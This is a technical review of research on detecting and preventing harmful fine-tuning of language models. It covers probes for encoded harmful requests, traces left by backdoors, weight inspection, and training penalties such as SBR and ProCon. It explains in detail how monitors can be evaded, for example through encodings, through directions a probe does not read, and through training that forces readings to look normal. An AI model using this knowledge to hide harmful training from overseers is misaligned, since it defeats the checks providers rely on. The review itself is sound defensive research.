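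Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones per million requests. A provider would need a much lower false-positive rate or a second, more careful check of flagged requests.

### Harm or merely encoding?

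Every encoded request in CIFR's tests was harmful. Youstra and colleagues did not define or test harmless use of the harmful models. A probe that flagged all encoded text would therefore have caught as many requests as one that recognised harm.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it leaves out harmless encoded requests. The study measured refusals by four chat models, not probes, using harmful and harmless requests on matching topics, both in plain text and encoded. The models refused 91% to 99% of harmful encoded requests, but their refusal rates for harmless encoded requests ranged from 30% to 99%. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both kinds, although in plain text it refused 92% of harmful requests and only 10% of harmless ones. With a second encoding, it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so how much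 a model loses its ability to distinguish the two depends on the encoding as well as the model.

A probe that reacts to unfamiliar formats could block ordinary requests from legitimate customers who fine-tune models on specialised notation. This is a problem even for a provider willing to block all encoded text because few customers need it. CIFR tests this risk only in part. The probe was at least 99.9% accurate on the protein-science models, but no benign model in the benchmark had learned an encoding.

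He, Sel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that hidden states carry information about harmfulness itself in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They fitted probes to the original Llama 3.1 8B, using plain-text conversations about biological weapons and harmless topics, and tested them on conversations in five encodings. In the original model, which could not read the encodings, the probes' AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67, not far above chance. After fine-tuning had taught the model to read them, the same frozen probes reached 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.999 for the best probe on plain text. The low scores before fine-tuning suggest that the format alone revealed little about which conversations were harmful.

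This appears to conflict with CIFR, where a probe fitted only to plain text did poorly on unseen encodings and improved sharply once its training included one family of encodings. Several differences could explain the conflict. CIFR reports accuracy at a threshold instead of AUROC, so its plain-text probe may have ranked requests well even though its scores had shifted relative to that threshold. He and colleagues also combined readings from all layers and many tokens, and looked for one narrow kind of harm. Their fine-tuning taught the model to understand encoded conversation but did not specifically train it to comply with harmful requests. Their result therefore shows that a model that can read an encoding also represents harm in it, but does not show that this representation survives training on harmful answers.

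### A signal spread over many directions

A linear probe reads one direction in the hidden state. Youstra and colleagues asked how many other directions would have served as well. They fitted a probe, removed from every hidden state the part that lay along the probe's direction, and fitted a new probe to what remained. If $u_k$ is the $k$-th direction, scaled to length 1, each round amounts to

$$h_{k+1} = h_k - (h_k \cdot u_k)\,u_k.$$

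Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. In a run of 500 rounds, the first 100 directions each separated harmful from harmless cases almost perfectly, on both training and test data. Later directions grew weaker but stayed better than chance until about the 300th.

The consequence for a monitor follows from the probe's formula. Its score is $w \cdot h + b$, so if fine-tuning moves a hidden state by some amount $\Delta$ at right angles to $w$, then

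$$w \cdot (h + \Delta) + b = w \cdot h + b.$$

The score does not change, however large $\Delta$ is, so a monitor that reads one direction can miss a harmful change in the other 99. If training lowers the score along one direction, the harm signal may still be readable along the others, and a provider could recover it by refitting the probe or using several probes at right angles to each other.

It is less certain that all 100 directions represent harm. CIFR's harmful and harmless cases also differ in format, source and often the model that processed them, and any of these differences could produce directions that separate the two groups. Youstra and colleagues tried to rule this out by pushing hidden states along single directions. A strong push could make the model answer a harmful request while leaving its answer to a harmless one largely unchanged. Along the first direction, however,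 strong pushes either way had this effect. If that direction simply measured harmfulness, pushing one way should have made refusal more likely, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the model in general.

CIFR also leaves two kinds of attack untested. First, its attackers do not know about the probe, and Youstra and colleagues did not examine attackers who adapt to it, a limit that He and colleagues also acknowledge in their own work. Second, CIFR covers only text in an explicit encoding, but disguised data can also convey harmful information through choices that look harmless in themselves. The probe was not trained on such data, and its performance on them is unknown.

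### Traces on unrelated text

If harmful fine-tuning left no mark outside encoded inputs, a provider that didn't know the encoding could do little. Research on narrow fine-tuning, in which all the training data concern one subject, gives some reason to doubt this. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens:

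$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl( h'(x_i) - h(x_i) \bigr)$$

$\bar{\delta}$ keeps any shift that all the texts share, while unrelated movements cancel. Representation drift, by contrast, ignores direction. Over 10,000 texts, movements of length 0.1 in random directions average to about 0.001, but a shared shift of 0.1 stays at 0.1. A model could therefore have small drift and still show a clear trace.

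To interpret the traces, the researchers translated them into likely words and also added them to the model's hidden states while it wrote. They gave the results to an AI agent and had it work out what the model had learned. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases after asking the models five questions. An agent without the traces did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. One model had developed a preference for cats after fine-tuning only on lists of numbers, in which a human reader would have seen no reference to cats. The agent discovered this preference from the trace without asking the model any questions.

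The cat result is encouraging for a provider, but it comes from a single model, and Minder and colleagues did not test encoded harmful data. They attribute the traces to overfitting, in which the model learns to represent whatever all its training examples have in common. Encoded examples share a format, so the trace might reveal the format but not the harm. The traces also weaken as the training data become more varied, and ordinary chat training leaves almost none, so a missing trace is not evidence that a model is safe.

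In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. The training used hundreds of models with known behaviours, none involving encoded text. They then added the adapter to nine models that had been fine-tuned on encoded data and behaved normally on plain inputs, and asked them ordinary questions in English. A summary of the answers listed the five most likely behaviours, and in 57.8% of runs one of the five correctly described the loss of refusals. This happened at least once for seven of the nine models. The answers never mentioned the encoding.

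Plain questions thus revealed something about the harmful training that the models' normal answers did not show. The method is not yet a reliable alarm, because the adapter also makes models report behaviours they do not have. The method also changes the model before questioning it, so its success does not mean that drift or an ordinary probe would look abnormal on the same questions. *CANARY* (2026) claims more broadly that harmful fine-tuning leaves a fingerprint in hidden states before it appears in outputs, but its argument concerns datasets in which a few per cent of the examples are harmful, not datasets whose harmful content is encoded.

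A provider can also inspect the model's weights, which do not depend on its choice of inputs. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for unusual directions in the difference between fine-tuned and original weights, without using the training data. It detected the backdoor in all five models of one collection. Analysing the fine-tuned weights alone gave perfect detection for only two of the five. A provider that runs its own fine-tuning service always has the original weights, so it can make the stronger comparison.

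In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods based on weights, hidden states and outputs. Their best method, which translates weight differences into words, ranked a word that named the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. They also found that a backdoor can be hidden from the weight-based methods but visible to the others, and vice versa, so a provider has good reason to use more than one kind of method.

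### Which readings look normal

Readings that compare a fine-tuned model with its original are likely to look normal on plain requests, though this is inferred from how the readings work and from experiments with other hidden behaviours. Harm is often detectable in readings taken on encoded requests. The table gives the evidence for each reading.

| Reading | On plain inputs | On encoded requests |
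|---|---|---|
| Representation drift | Close to that of a benign fine-tuned model, judging by backdoored models | Likely to be high for any model that has learned the format |
| Refusal direction | Should look normal if plain requests still produce refusals in the same way; not measured directly | Not measured |
| Frozen probe fitted to plain text | Should look normal | Ranks harm well in He and colleagues' tests; poor accuracy in CIFR |
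| Probe fitted to several fine-tuned models | At least 99.6% accurate on benign fine-tuned models | Catches 96.8–99.5% of harmful requests in unseen encodings |
| Average difference in hidden states | Often abnormal after narrow fine-tuning, even on unrelated text; not tested for encoded harmful data | Not measured |

None of these studies compared fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data in the same encoding and equal amounts. Until someone does, a provider that sees an unusual reading in a model fine-tuned on encoded data cannot tell how much of it comes from the harmful content and how much from the encoding.

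## Limiting how far weights and representations may move

A provider can limit drift during fine-tuning by adding a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the original. The penalty may make the model safer, but it also makes low measured drift weaker evidence of safety.

### How much a normal reading is worth

Suppose that 10% of fine-tuned models are unsafe, and that a monitor gives a normal reading for 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe, and 810 of those give a normal reading. The other 100 are unsafe, and 20 of those do. A provider that sees a normal reading can therefore put the risk at

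$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{normal}) = \frac{20}{20 + 810} \approx 2.4\%.$$

A normal reading cuts the risk by about three quarters, but only because unsafe models give normal readings less often than safe ones. If training forces every reading to be normal, all 1,000 models pass and 100 of them are still unsafe. The risk after a normal reading is then 10%, the same as before the reading.

Few constraints work that perfectly. If 99% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones end up with normal readings, a normal reading lowers the risk that a model is unsafe only from 10% to 9.6%. An abnormal reading raises it to 36%, since 9 safe models and 5 unsafe ones out of every 1,000 would give one. A provider that trains on a reading should therefore still investigate abnormal results, though a normal result offers little reassurance.

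The AI Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* works through a similar example for alignment in general. It assumes that 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who uses the test only to select among trained models, discarding every one that fails, ends up with an aligned model half the time. Penalising failure during training changes the model itself, and if a small change in the weights is enough to turn a fail into a pass, the chance of an aligned model is probably still about 10%. The post concedes that this second figure is a judgement, not a theorem, because nobody can be sure how a penalty alters training.

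In the fine-tuning example, selection would make the provider throw away 90 safe models along with 80 unsafe ones. Selection can also fail if the methods tend to succeed or fail together, as one reader of the post pointed out. A provider has this problem if it keeps retraining on one customer's data until a version passes. If the data make every version unsafe, and each version has a 20% chance of a normal reading, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will pass. The provider should count the failed attempts as evidence against the dataset.

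A constraint may still reduce the number of unsafe models, but showing this requires separate evidence. If a penalty cut the share of unsafe models from 10% to 4%, a provider would have good reason to use it. Each constrained model would then have a 4% chance of being unsafe, whatever reading the constraint enforced, and the provider could detect the improvement only by testing the models' behavior.

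*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind on a KL penalty, a training term that keeps a model's output probabilities close to those of the original. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The penalty was quite effective at preventing this. But it also made the models learn poorly on an artificial arithmetic task whose answers differ sharply from the original model's, so fine-tuning with the penalty would work less well for some customers.

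A reply to the forum post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some indicators of alignment are more useful for training and others as checks kept out of training. A provider with several indicators therefore has to decide how to use each one.

### Penalties on distance

The simplest constraint on movement adds the squared distance between the new weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$ to the ordinary training loss:

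$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly training resists movement. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from research on forgetting in neural networks, refines this by penalising changes more heavily in weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Lisa, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data, and limits how far the weights drift.

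Other defences act on hidden states. LDIFS replaces the distance between weights with the distance between the hidden states that the two models compute for the same text. Kaczér and colleagues apply it at every token but, to save memory, only at every fifth layer. LDIFS was designed to stop models from forgetting concepts they had already learned and, as *SLDR* (2026) notes, was not originally a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

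Vaccine acts before the customer's data arrive. It artificially disturbs the model's hidden states while training it to keep refusing, in the hope that later drift will do less damage.

These methods assume that a model loses its safety by moving too far from the original. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) set out to test this assumption in *Safety Anchor*. It must hold at the extreme, since a model that has not moved at all is the original. But a constraint is useful only if it allows enough movement for the model to learn the customer's task, and that much movement might also be enough to make the model harmful.

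### Harm at a constant distance

Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples while penalising its distance from the original model. A classifier judged the model's answers to 1,000 unseen harmful requests, and the percentage it judged harmful was the model's harmful score. For comparison, they trained the same model, without a penalty, on the harmless task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

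The first test limited how far the weights could move. Between step 60 and step 600, their distance from the starting weights fell from 0.90 to 0.88, while the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. The film-review model's weights had moved by more than 2.

The second test limited representation drift across all layers. Between step 120 and step 480, average drift stayed at about 35, again less than in the film-review model, while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. (These are raw distances, so 35 is not comparable with Cao and colleagues' relative figures.)

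A provider measuring either distance would have seen almost the same value at both points, even though the model rarely gave harmful answers at one and usually did at the other. A cut-off loose enough to allow the film-review model would also have allowed the harmful one. The comparison with the film-review model is weaker evidence, because only the harmful runs had a penalty, which naturally makes a model move less. The change within each run is better evidence because the model, data and penalty stayed the same.

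The tests covered one model and one penalty strength for each kind of distance. A strong enough penalty would prevent the harm, but the tests do not show how much useful learning would remain. They do show that a constraint can hold a distance steady and well within the range of harmless training without keeping the model safe.

### Drift in guard models

A study of guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests on behalf of other models, also compares drift with behaviour. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, with and without a penalty on movement. Their penalty did not cover the whole hidden state. For each chosen layer, they picked 32 directions intended to capture the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the original model, and penalised movement along those:

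$$L_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{\ell} \bigl\lVert F_\ell \odot U_\ell \bigl( h'_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x) \bigr) \bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $U_\ell$ projects the change at layer $\ell$ onto the 32 directions, and $F_\ell$ multiplies each component by a weight that is larger for directions along which the hidden states have large values. The training loss includes the average of this penalty over a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts.

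The table shows drift along those directions at the last layer and the models' responses to 20 harmful prompts. A keyword search classified each response as a refusal, compliance or neither.

| Guard model | Version | Drift | Refused | Complied | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Original | 0 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Granite Guardian | Fine-tuned | 48.64 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Granite Guardian | Fine-tuned with penalty | 30.44 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
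| LlamaGuard-3 | Original | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Fine-tuned | 45.99 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Fine-tuned with penalty | 38.00 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Original | 0 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Fine-tuned | 17.21 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| WildGuard | Fine-tuned with penalty | 17.17 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

The number of prompts a model complies with never differs by more than one between versions of the same model, so this test cannot show whether drift predicts compliance. Refusals vary more, but the measure is poorly suited to guard models, since even the original LlamaGuard-3 neither refused nor produced harmful content for 18 of the 20 prompts.

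WildGuard was also tested on a larger set of requests, drawn from four collections of harmful requests, with another model judging whether each attack succeeded. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the original model, 17.1% against the version fine-tuned without the penalty, and 3.6% against the version fine-tuned with it. Drift in the two fine-tuned versions differed by only 0.04. This result agrees with the stress tests of Lu and colleagues, and it was obtained with harmless training data. It also illustrates how a penalty can make a model safer without noticeably changing the measurement it penalises.

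Hossain and colleagues conclude that measures of structure, such as how well harmful and harmless prompts separate, predict safety better than drift does. Their results are mixed. WildGuard's separation score, which resembles d′, rose slightly from 0.97 to 1.01 after ordinary fine-tuning, while its refusals fell from seven to one. Granite Guardian's score, its refusals, and the distance between its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts all fell to zero, and its outputs became incoherent. Training seems more likely to have broken the whole model than to have removed only its safety.

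### Why a constraint leaves so much free

Lu and colleagues attribute their results to redundancy, meaning that a model has many more adjustable parameters than a constraint fixes. A LoRA adapter of the size they used, with rank 16 on every linear layer of Llama 3.1 8B, has about 42 million. Fixing the total distance places only one condition on all of them together. The settings that satisfy it form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, and training can move along that surface indefinitely.

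Holding hidden states in place fixes more. Suppose a provider takes eight requests and fixes the hidden state at one position in all 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per layer. That makes about a million conditions. A small change $\delta$ in the adapter leaves every one of these numbers unchanged, to a first approximation, if

$$J\delta = 0,$$

where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each fixed number responds to each adjustable one. With a million rows and 42 million columns, $J$ leaves at least 41 million independent directions free. A penalty on the refusal direction alone, or on a frozen probe's score, fixes far fewer numbers.

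A constraint that leaves some directions free might still prevent harm if every route to harmful answers disturbs something it protects. Lu and colleagues offer some evidence against this possibility. Harmful behaviour returned in all eight of their trials that confined training to a small, randomly chosen part of the weight space. Harmful solutions therefore seem to be common, which is also a reason not to monitor movement along only a few known danger directions. But these trials did not penalise distance, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

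### Anchoring the final hidden state

If a model can reach the same output by many internal routes, a constraint should do more good where the routes meet. At the last layer, the model gives each possible next token $t$ a score

$$\text{score}(t) = h \cdot w_t,$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_t$ is a fixed vector belonging to that token. Whatever has changed in earlier layers, the model cannot begin its answer differently unless this hidden state changes.

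Lu and colleagues therefore propose Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR). The provider chooses $K$ harmful requests as anchors and stores the original model's final hidden state at the last token of each. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert h'(x_i) - h(x_i) \rVert^2.$$

The main experiments used eight anchors and $\lambda = 50$. The provider does not have to find the harmful examples in the customer's data.

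The SBR experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and training sets in which 10% of the examples were harmful and the rest came from one of four ordinary tasks. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Defence | What it does | Harmful score | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| Lisa | Limits movement of the weights | 52.45 | 73.50 |
| Booster | Trains the model beforehand to resist harmful updates | 62.33 | 73.66 |
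| Vaccine | Trains the model beforehand to withstand drift | 62.53 | 73.34 |
| DeepAlign | Keeps the probabilities of the first few output tokens close to the original's | 25.10 | 76.04 |
| SBR | Anchors the final hidden state on eight harmful requests | 5.68 | 78.17 |

SBR kept the harmful score low without reducing average performance on the customer's task. With 30% harmful data, the score was 7.3 on Llama, 6.2 on a Qwen model and 10.3 on a Gemma model. On the film-review task, a single anchor lowered the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6.

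The best evidence for the redundancy explanation comes from applying the same penalty to different layers. The harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30 and 5.8 at layer 32, the last layer. When the penalty is applied to an earlier layer, the layers after it can rebuild a harmful answer. Guo and colleagues' experiments with copied hidden states also suggested that later layers can undo an earlier repair.

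The poor results for Vaccine and Booster fit a wider pattern. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences, including these two, to four open-weight models and then fine-tuned the models on harmful data. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest rise was only 0.02, so some defences were weaker than others. All six are applied before release, and nothing enforces the protection afterwards. A fine-tuning service has an advantage because the provider can apply a constraint throughout training.

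### A harder test of SBR

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained much weaker results with SBR in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. They fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples with no harmless data mixed in, then tested them on requests for malicious code. A language model judged whether each answer gave harmful content. On average, undefended models gave harmful content in response to 95.08% of requests, compared with 73.06% for models trained with SBR.

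The original models had already answered 52.03% of these requests, so SBR prevented about half of the increase. Lisa did better, at 47.37%, reversing the order that Lu and colleagues found. Part of Lisa's advantage may be spurious, because it made one of the five models produce repetitive, useless text, and the judge counted unusable answers as failed attacks.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Tian and colleagues used entirely harmful data, a learning rate 20 times higher and a different kind of request. Each group also compared existing defences with a new one of its own. SBR scored 5.68 with mostly harmless data and the lower learning rate, so a provider should not expect that score under all conditions.

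The reasoning behind SBR also has a gap, because the final hidden state at the end of the prompt determines only the first token of the answer, and a model can open with a refusal and then comply. Tian and colleagues looked at 32 requests for which one fine-tuned model without a defence had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal. The model still gave harmful content for 22 of them.

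The paper's own method, SafeHold, therefore combines two training terms. One keeps the first token's probabilities close to the original model's on eight harmful requests, and the other trains the model to produce a complete refusal. Together they reduced average attack success to 23.05%. The first-token term alone left it at 71.91%, close to the figure for SBR, and the complete-refusal term alone left it at 43.34%. Strengthening the first-token term did not reliably help. On Llama 3.1 8B, raising that term's weight from 0.6 to 1.5 reduced attack success from 76.7% to 47.2%, but raising it to 3 increased attack success to 92.4%.

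### Readings from an anchored model

SBR constrains the distance on the anchors during training. A small distance confirms that the model will begin its answers to those eight requests much as before, but it provides little evidence about other requests. Lu and colleagues' evidence that their models were safe came from 1,000 judged answers.

The distance on harmful requests that were not anchors is more promising, because no term in the training loss fixes it directly. In the original model, unseen harmful requests had an average squared distance of 2.5 from one anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless inputs. The harmful requests still clustered around that anchor after training with SBR. But the harmless inputs were film reviews, so some of the difference may reflect the form of the text rather than its harmfulness.

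To find out whether this second distance can reveal a failure, a provider would have to compare its values in anchored models that still refuse and anchored models that comply. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that models that comply would not be hard to find. The distance would still miss a model that opens with a refusal and then complies, so the provider would also need to read complete answers.

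Lu and colleagues did not test encoded requests, which raise a further difficulty, but they did test a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. On requests with the trigger, the harmful score was 65.68 without a defence, 31.4 with Lisa and 4.7 with SBR. None of the anchors contained the trigger, so the protection extended to requests that did not exactly match the anchors' form.

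The requests in that test were in plain English with the trigger added, and the original model could interpret them. It cannot interpret encoded requests, so there is no obvious reason for their hidden states to lie near those of plain harmful requests, and holding the plain requests' states in place may not affect the encoded ones. A provider that knew the encoding could use encoded requests as anchors, which would keep the model unable to interpret them. The same anchors might also keep a legitimate customer's model from learning a similar notation.

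## Holding the refusal direction in place

SBR holds a model's whole final hidden state in place on a few chosen requests. ProCon holds only one component of each hidden state in place, but does so at every layer and on every training example. Du and colleagues designed this penalty after they saw the refusal direction turn during fine-tuning, and it is based on the idea that this turning is a main cause of lost refusals.

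### The ProCon penalty

Du and colleagues fine-tuned chat versions of LLaMA2 7B, LLaMA3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues for ten epochs (passes through the data). The refusal direction turned fastest in the first epoch. They suggest this is because the training loss starts high, which makes the early weight updates large. In the two LLaMA models the direction tended to turn more in deeper layers, while in Qwen2 it turned most in the middle layers.

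To apply ProCon, a provider computes the original model's refusal direction at each layer $\ell$ and scales it to length 1, giving $\hat r_\ell$. The projection $\hat r_\ell \cdot h$ measures how far a hidden state lies along that direction. The provider records this number in the original model for every token of every training answer, then penalises any change during fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell} \sum_{j} \bigl| \hat r_\ell \cdot \bigl( h'_{\ell,j} - h_{\ell,j} \bigr) \bigr|$$

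Here $j$ indexes the tokens of an answer, and the penalty is an average over training examples. In the constant version, $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training. Raising it to 1 or 2 made the models safer but worse at learning the task.

The warm-up version avoids this trade-off by applying the strong penalty only at the start, when the refusal direction turns fastest, and then switching to ordinary fine-tuning with no penalty. The LLaMA models needed about four warm-up epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen. Keeping a weak penalty after the warm-up brought small and inconsistent gains.

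Du and colleagues also added 1,000 safety examples to the training data. A customer's data are usually benign, so the model's hidden states on them tend to lie on the harmless side of the refusal direction. A penalty on those examples alone therefore gives a weak signal about the harmful side. With the safety examples, the models needed about half as many warm-up epochs.

### Separating the penalty from the safety data

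The safety tests used two sets of plain harmful requests and four sets of jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusals. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained nothing from a list of refusal phrases. The table gives the average attack success rate over the six sets.

| Training | LLaMA2, benign data | LLaMA2, 100 harmful examples added | LLaMA3, benign data | Qwen2, benign data |
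|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1% | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 67.1% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Constant penalty | 28.8% | 56.0% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Warm-up penalty | 20.5% | 39.8% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Safety data, no penalty | 35.3% | 46.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Constant penalty and safety data | 17.0% | 21.6% | 12.5% | 21.2% |
| Warm-up penalty and safety data | 12.9% | 15.2% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

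Only the LLaMA2 experiments separate the effect of the safety data from that of the warm-up penalty. With harmful examples in the training set, the safety data alone lowered attack success by 21 points, from 67.1% to 46.4%. Adding the penalty lowered it by another 31 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the reasoning task.

The LLaMA3 result is harder to attribute to the penalty. Alone, the constant penalty lowered attack success by only 9 points and the warm-up penalty by 33. Adding safety data to the constant penalty lowered it by another 50. SWAT, a defence that first trains the parts of a model that matter least for safety, reached 11.0% with the same data. No run used safety data alone, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 71.3% to 9.2% came from the penalty.

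Even the LLaMA2 comparison doesn't separate two possible effects of the safety examples. They can teach the model how to respond to harmful requests, and they can also let the penalty hold the projections steady on such requests. Training on the safety examples while applying the penalty only to the customer's data could separate these effects, but Du and colleagues did not report such a test.

The phrase list is also a crude measure, since it counts an answer that opens with an apology and then complies as a failed attack. Du and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. When LLaMA2 was fine-tuned with harmful examples, the constant penalty reduced attack success by 11 points but lowered the average rating only from 3.76 to 3.63. The full method lowered the rating to 1.61, so its benefit also appears when the phrase list is not used.

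### What a steady direction shows

As a second kind of evidence for their explanation, Du and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction after fine-tuning and found that ProCon had brought its cosine with the original direction closer to 1. This is close, but not identical, to what the penalty enforces.

Suppose the penalty worked perfectly, even on the harmful and harmless requests used to compute the direction. Every projection onto $r$ would then be unchanged, so the new direction could differ from the old one only by some vector $e$ at right angles to it:

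$$r' = r + e, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r \rVert^2 + \lVert e \rVert^2}}$$

If $e$ were as long as $r$, the cosine would fall to 0.71 with no penalty. A cosine near 1 therefore shows slightly more than that the training term worked, because the effect also had to carry over from training answers to other requests, and from answer tokens to the end of the prompt. In the warm-up version, the direction stayed steadier even though the second stage of training had no penalty.

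None of this shows that the models were safe. The most useful cases for checking that are models that received the penalty and still complied often, such as LLaMA3 with the constant penalty, where attack success was 62.7%. Du and colleagues write that ProCon reduced the turning in all three models, which would mean that LLaMA3's refusal direction was steadier even though most attacks still succeeded. But they show the cosines only as curves across the layers, without giving values, and only for benign data. They report no cosines for LLaMA2 with harmful examples, where attack success was still 56.0% with the constant penalty and 39.8% with the warm-up. Their results therefore do not show whether the cosine separates the penalised models that became safe from those that did not.

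Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide the numbers for a related comparison. They put no penalty on the refusal direction, so the cosine could vary freely. The table gives averages over three orderings of their three tasks.

| Added to the three tasks | Mistral-7B, cosine | Mistral-7B, harmful compliance | Llama-3-8B, cosine | Llama-3-8B, harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 1 | 52.1% | 1 | 5.8% |
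| Nothing | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Refusals and helpful answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Matching the original's output scores | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

On Mistral, two kinds of training rotated the refusal direction by nearly the same amount, but one resulting model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the other with 1.0%. The amount of rotation was no more informative when the direction barely moved, with compliance of 46.7% at a cosine of 0.976 and 7.1% at a cosine of 0.960.

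The cosine is a better guide to whether a model has changed than to whether it is safe. The models trained only to match the original's outputs kept its refusal direction and roughly its rate of harmful compliance. That original rate was low for Llama, at 5.8%, but high for Mistral, at 52.1%.

### Harmful requests outside the training data

ProCon's penalty on a customer's benign examples does not directly limit changes in the projections of harmful requests. Suppose the average projection is 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones, and fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to 1. If the projections of the benign training examples have not moved, the penalty is zero, even though the gap has shrunk by three quarters. Cao and colleagues saw much the same pattern in models trained without a penalty.

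The penalty on benign requests partly carries over to harmful ones, because the same weights process both. On LLaMA2, holding the projections on benign data in place more than halved attack success. On LLaMA3, the warm-up penalty nearly halved it, but the constant penalty lowered it by only 9 points. A provider therefore cannot assume that a low penalty on the customer's examples means the model still treats unseen harmful requests as before. The provider has to measure the projections on a separate set of harmful requests, and that measurement also becomes less informative if the penalised examples included similar requests.

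### Refusal along several directions

ProCon builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which adding the refusal direction induced refusals and removing it largely disabled them. These results show that the direction strongly influences refusal, but not that it is the only direction that does.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for other directions with the same effects and found whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination

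$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of $k$ basis directions at right angles to each other. The study found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A penalty on one direction in a five-dimensional cone leaves four independent ones free to change.

The refusal direction also varies with the reason for refusing. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of help with crime and of requests too vague to answer. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The refusals differed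 mainly in style.

These results only partly weaken the case for using a single direction as a safety monitor. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, most safety refusals disappeared. The refusals that survived, at rates of roughly 30% to 50%, were mostly in categories such as vague requests or requests beyond the model's abilities. One direction may therefore capture most of what a provider cares about in the original model.

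Fine-tuning can make refusal less dependent on the refusal direction. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's removal test on Llama, the share of refusals that depended on the direction fell from 69% to 6% after training on refusals. They caution that this does not prove refusal had spread over several directions, since a single direction at another layer could also explain the drop.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position where the refusal direction is found. A provider that always reads the same layer may see a weaker signal because the direction has moved. ProCon partly allows for this by applying its penalty to every layer. On LLaMA2 with benign data, attack success was 28.8% with the constant penalty on all layers and 48.3% with it on the last layer only.

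That result seems to conflict with the SBR experiments, where a constraint worked best by far at the last layer. But SBR fixes all 4,096 numbers of the last hidden state on harmful requests, whereas ProCon fixes one number per token on whatever examples the customer supplies. Even with ProCon at the last layer, fine-tuning can still change the model's answer by moving the hidden state in other directions.

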